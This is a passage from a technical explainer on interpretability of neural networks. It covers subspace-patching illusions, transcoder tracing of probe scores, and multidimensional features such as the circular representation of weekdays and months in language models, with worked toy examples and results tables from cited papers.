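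If the output does change, the removal may have damaged something other than the concept. In the earlier example with overlapping classes, the concept adds (1, 0) and an unrelated attribute adds a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). Removing the direction (1, 0) also alters the unrelated attribute, turning (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). Removing a random direction for comparison shows how much damage any removal does, but not which attribute caused the change.

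### When an intervention creates its own effect

Researchers can also replace one input's projection onto one or more directions with another input's projection, a technique called subspace patching. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that the output can change to match the second input even when the network does not store the attribute along those directions.

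An example layer with three neurons shows why. Suppose the concept is either present or absent, and the next layer computes 2n₂ + n₃, where n₂ and n₃ are the values of neurons 2 and 3.

| Neuron | Concept present | Concept absent | Weight in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and only neuron 3 causes this difference. Neuron 1 varies with the concept but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0.

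The direction u = (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives neuron 3 no weight. The projection onto u is 0.71 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so u separates the classes perfectly. Setting the projection of (1, 0, 1) to 0 means subtracting (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives (0.5, −0.5, 1). The output is then 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, the same as when the concept is absent. But the intervention worked only because it pushed neuron 2 to a value that it never takes, so the result does not confirm that the network reads the concept along u.

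Patching neurons 1 and 2 in full exposes the problem. It changes (1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model that had to choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one direction in an MLP layer lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. In the direction that Makelov and colleagues tested, the disconnected part distinguished the inputs much better than the part that caused the effect, as in the toy case. They found the same illusion with 100-dimensional subspaces.

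Checking that the edited vector stays a normal size won't detect the problem, because the edit is never longer than the difference between the two original vectors. In the toy example, the edit has length 0.71, while the originals are 1.41 apart. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful, since the intervention does control the output. That reply supports the direction as a way to control the network, which is also all that a successful steering experiment establishes. It doesn't support the claim that the network relies on the direction when nobody intervenes.

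### Tracing a probe's score

Another approach starts by finding which parts of the network produce the probe's score, before changing any activations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) does this with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active features at a time. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders lets researchers trace contributions from feature to feature through the network. Earlier work traced these contributions to the score of the next token, while Palit and colleagues trace them to the projection onto a probe's direction.

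They applied the method to probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For toxicity, two features in the first layer accounted for much of the score. One responded to insults about a person's intelligence, the other to swear words and slurs. For the other concepts, some of the most informative features were cues from the dataset:

- A feature for sentiment occurred in 87 of 100 cases but responded about equally to positive and negative reviews, so it seems to recognise the kind of text.
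- A feature for reasoning responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". It appeared for 71 reasoning prompts and for none of the prompts that required only recall, probably because the reasoning questions often ask for a choice between two things.
- A feature for falsehood responded to names of cities and countries. The false statements in the dataset included ones such as "The Capital of France is Berlin".

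Tracing can show that a direction doesn't match its intended concept, even without test data from a shifted distribution. A researcher who sees that the "reasoning" score depends on the word "or" can collect better examples.

Palit and colleagues then removed groups of features and recorded the average probe score and how often the model's top choice for the next token changed. They distinguished features that contributed only to the probe's score, only to the next token, or to both.

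| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity figures show that much of a probe's score can disappear without changing the next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent a concept and generate the output. But they selected the "probe only" features because the trace to the next token didn't include them, so removing these features should have little effect on that token if the tracing works. The features that contribute to both the probe's score and the next token are harder to reconcile with separate mechanisms. Removing them lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the "probe only" features did, and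 nearly eliminated the truthfulness score. A concept could also influence later words in the answer, which the test didn't measure.

The results were less clear in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the "probe only" features for truthfulness barely changed the score, although the toxicity results resembled those in Gemma.

The method also depends on the transcoders. If a transcoder merges two features or misses one, the trace will too. A transcoder can also preserve patterns in the data that the network doesn't use. If an MLP only rotates vectors that happen to lie along a curve, a transcoder may learn separate features for different stretches of the curve before and after the rotation, even though the MLP applies the same rotation to every point.

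## Whether one direction is enough

A single concept direction suits a yes-or-no concept such as "striped". An attribute with many values, such as temperature or the day of the week, may need more than one threshold or projection.

### Middle values and circles

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "cold", "moderate" and "hot" as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). A threshold of 1.5 on neuron 1 separates "hot" from the other two, and a threshold of 0.5 separates "cold". But no single threshold on any projection separates "moderate", because its activation vector is the average of the other two, so its projection always lies halfway between theirs. Neuron 1's activation is still enough to identify "moderate", but this takes two thresholds: the activation must be above 0.5 and below 1.5.

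If the three activation vectors don't lie on a straight line, "moderate" has its own direction. For example, with the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), neuron 2 is 1 for "moderate" and 0 for the others, while neuron 1 still increases in order from 0 to 1 to 2.

On a circle, a single projection loses information no matter how many thresholds one uses. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart. The projection onto Wednesday's vector is the cosine of the angle from Wednesday:

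| Day | Projection onto Wednesday's vector |
|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Thursday | 0.62 |
| Monday and Friday | −0.22 |
| Sunday and Saturday | −0.90 |

A projection of 0.62 could mean Tuesday or Thursday. Turning the direction 13 degrees towards Thursday gives each day a different projection, but their order is then Wednesday, Thursday, Tuesday, Friday, Monday, Saturday, Sunday. The point midway between Thursday and Friday also has the same projection as Tuesday. A second projection, at right angles to the first, removes the ambiguity.

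### Days and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for shapes like this in language models. Two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane, so they first had to define what makes a feature truly two-dimensional. They call a feature with parts a and b reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes makes one of these conditions true:

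- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The inputs fall into two separate groups, and b is zero throughout one of them. This covers features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog that each have their own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two independent parts or shows it to be a mixture, with a share of its points on a line. A continuous circle is irreducible, but seven separate points on it are strictly not, because a line through any two of them holds 2/7 of the inputs. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is. Their separability index is the information one part gives about the other, at the rotation where that information is smallest. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around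 a line. For the weekdays, these were 0.95 bits and 47.5%, which made the weekdays look less reducible than a typical feature.

Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays with sparse autoencoders, which tend to break a circle into pieces. Four decoder vectors, pointing both ways along two axes, can rebuild all seven days. With Monday on an axis, the average sparsity penalty is 1.27λ, compared with λ for a separate feature for each day, so training favours seven features. Neighbouring days then have decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.62, and a researcher can reassemble the circle by grouping similar vectors. Engels and colleagues grouped the features this way, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most.

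In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. The days and months also did so in Mistral 7B, a larger model. But when Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by the two indices combined, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Many groups without an obvious meaning also scored high, and the researchers say they don't know why they found so few interpretable ones.

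Questions such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but can't do this arithmetic with them, answering only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers reduced the activation vector at the token for the day or month to its five main components. They then fitted two projections, which define a plane, to place each day or month at its position on a circle. They replaced that position with the position of another day or month and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. If the plane contains the information the model uses to answer, the model should respond as if the question had named the other day or month. In early layers, this worked almost as well as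 replacing the whole activation vector, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged.

The researchers fitted these projections to labels that gave each day's position, which weakens the evidence for a circle. In a layer with thousands of neurons, two projections can usually place seven average vectors in any arrangement, even a circle with the days in the wrong order. Using only five components limits the possible arrangements. The plane from the sparse autoencoder is a better check, because the researchers found it without weekday labels. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score after each intervention, so a negative number means the intervention worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the result was −2.01 in the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the fitted projections. At layer 6, the autoencoder's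 plane from layer 8 still worked (−2.32), but the projections fitted at layer 8 did not (0.03).

Seven points on a circle could still be seven separate features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests that one multidimensional feature would be a more natural description if the model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activation vectors shifted towards the next day. However, they plotted layer 30, and in the arithmetic task the model had already copied the day to the final token by about layer 17, so it may not use the in-between positions for the arithmetic.

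### Good probes for points on a curve

A successful probe doesn't show that a feature is one-dimensional. On the weekday circle, a threshold of 0.8 on the projection onto Wednesday's vector separates Wednesday from every other day, since no other day exceeds 0.62. The same threshold works for each of the other days on its own vector. A researcher who trained seven probes would get seven AUROCs of 1 and might conclude that the layer has seven one-dimensional features.

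Comparing the average activation vectors for the days of the week can reveal that they lie on a circle. If they lay on a straight line, the difference between any two averages would point in the same direction or the opposite one. On the circle, the direction from one day's average to the next turns by about 51 degrees with each day.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The activation vectors for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. A classifier with one weight vector for each of nine means picked the correct mean 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse and worse on pairs of means further along the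 curve.

The mean could still rise steadily from 300 to 700 along a different direction. In the example of the bent temperature line, the direction from "cold" to "moderate", (0.71, 0.71), gives "moderate" and "hot" the same projection, but the activation of neuron 1 still puts all three in order.

Curvature also causes problems for steering. The point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre of the weekday circle, so it hardly represents any day. Sarfati and colleagues saw a similar effect when they steered a model's predictions from a mean of 300 towards 700 along the difference between average activation vectors. When the predictions averaged 500, they were spread much too widely. Following a curve through the average activation vectors kept the spread closer to the correct value. These experiments used only numerical prompts, and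 mostly one small model.

### Curves, regions and blocks

Several research groups have proposed replacing single directions with larger units. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for temperature, age, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Sparse autoencoders could rebuild these curves, but only in fragments, with some features covering a narrow stretch and others overlapping. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this helps explain why autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, because many sets of directions can rebuild the same curve equally well.

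#### Regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions using a mixture of factor analysers (MFA). Each region has a centre μ and ten directions w₁ to w₁₀ of its own, and the method approximates an activation vector in that region as

a ≈ μ + z₁w₁ + … + z₁₀w₁₀.

The centre gives the general theme, such as film genres, and the values z₁ to z₁₀ give the position within it. The researchers fitted up to 32,000 regions without labels.

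The researchers tested whether changing part of an activation vector could change one attribute in a language model's computation, such as the continent a city is in. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three tasks about geography and one about multiple-choice questions. For the autoencoder and MFA, they used labels to select the relevant parts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
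|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| Principal components | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| Coordinates chosen with labels (DBM) | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| MFA | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| Subspace fitted with labels (DAS) | 78.4 | 76.5 |

In Gemma, the centres alone were enough for the geography tasks. For multiple-choice questions, dropping the directions within regions cut accuracy from 80% to 39%.

Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving activation vectors towards a region's centre. This worked better in most settings than adding an autoencoder direction or a mean difference. The comparison with autoencoders is uneven, because each method had to produce its own concepts, and a broad theme may be easier to produce than a narrow one. Both prompting and ReFT-r1, which uses labels to learn a single direction for each concept, steered better than MFA.

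#### Blocks

MFA assigns each activation vector mainly to one region, which is a drawback if the vector is a sum of several concepts. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead groups an autoencoder's directions into blocks that switch on and off together. A block-sparse featurizer keeps the few blocks with the largest overall values and allows negative values, so one block can cover a whole circle.

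They first tested this on artificial data made by adding points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. Their three versions recovered 93 to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53% and MFA 38%. The data matched the assumption behind the blocks, so the test shows that the method works when the assumption holds, but not that real networks satisfy it.

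Nobody knows the true shapes in the image model DINOv3, and larger blocks always improve the reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions took the fewest bits, and they took fewer than single directions at every dictionary size tested.

Part of the saving comes from using fewer bits to list which directions are active. There are 70 ways to choose four active directions out of eight, which takes 6.1 bits to specify. If the directions come in pairs that are active together, there are only six ways, which takes 2.6 bits. This calculation treats all combinations as equally likely. A description that took account of which autoencoder features tend to occur together could reduce the difference.

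In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun found that blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average. They conclude that most concepts in vision models appear to be multidimensional. But their measure counts only how many dimensions the values spread over, so two independent attributes in the same block would also count as two dimensions. Engels and colleagues would call that feature reducible.

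The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a clearer case. Earlier researchers had found separate neurons and autoencoder features for curves at different angles. A single block responded to curves at every angle, and the position within the block gave the angle. Fel and colleagues don't expect blocks to suit every kind of network, and they suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied to it directly.

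### The case for single directions

One number is enough for many purposes, such as measuring how much of a company report concerns the environment. Fel, Kowal and Byun concede that treating concepts as straight lines has taken sparse autoencoders "quite far".

Several projections can also describe a curved set. Engels and colleagues called the first version of their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), but changed the title after other researchers pointed out that "linear" need not mean "one-dimensional". The weekday circle lies in a plane, so two projections give the position on it. Olah thinks the important claims are that the vectors for different features add together and that a stronger feature has a longer vector, both of which can be true of a circle.

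Olah adds that each point on a curve defines a direction from the origin with a fixed meaning, so a property chosen in advance, as in probing, still corresponds to a direction. Wednesday does have such a direction, but projecting onto a property's direction doesn't always distinguish that property from others. If "cold", "moderate" and "hot" are at (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), they point in three different directions but have the same projection onto the direction of "moderate".

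A more flexible function of the activation vector is also easier to fit to almost anything, as Hewitt and Liang showed by training probes on random tags. A researcher who claims to have found a circle can run a similar control by shuffling the order of the days, fitting the projections again and testing both versions on new prompts. If the shuffled version fits just as well, the fit is no evidence that the network arranges the days in calendar order.
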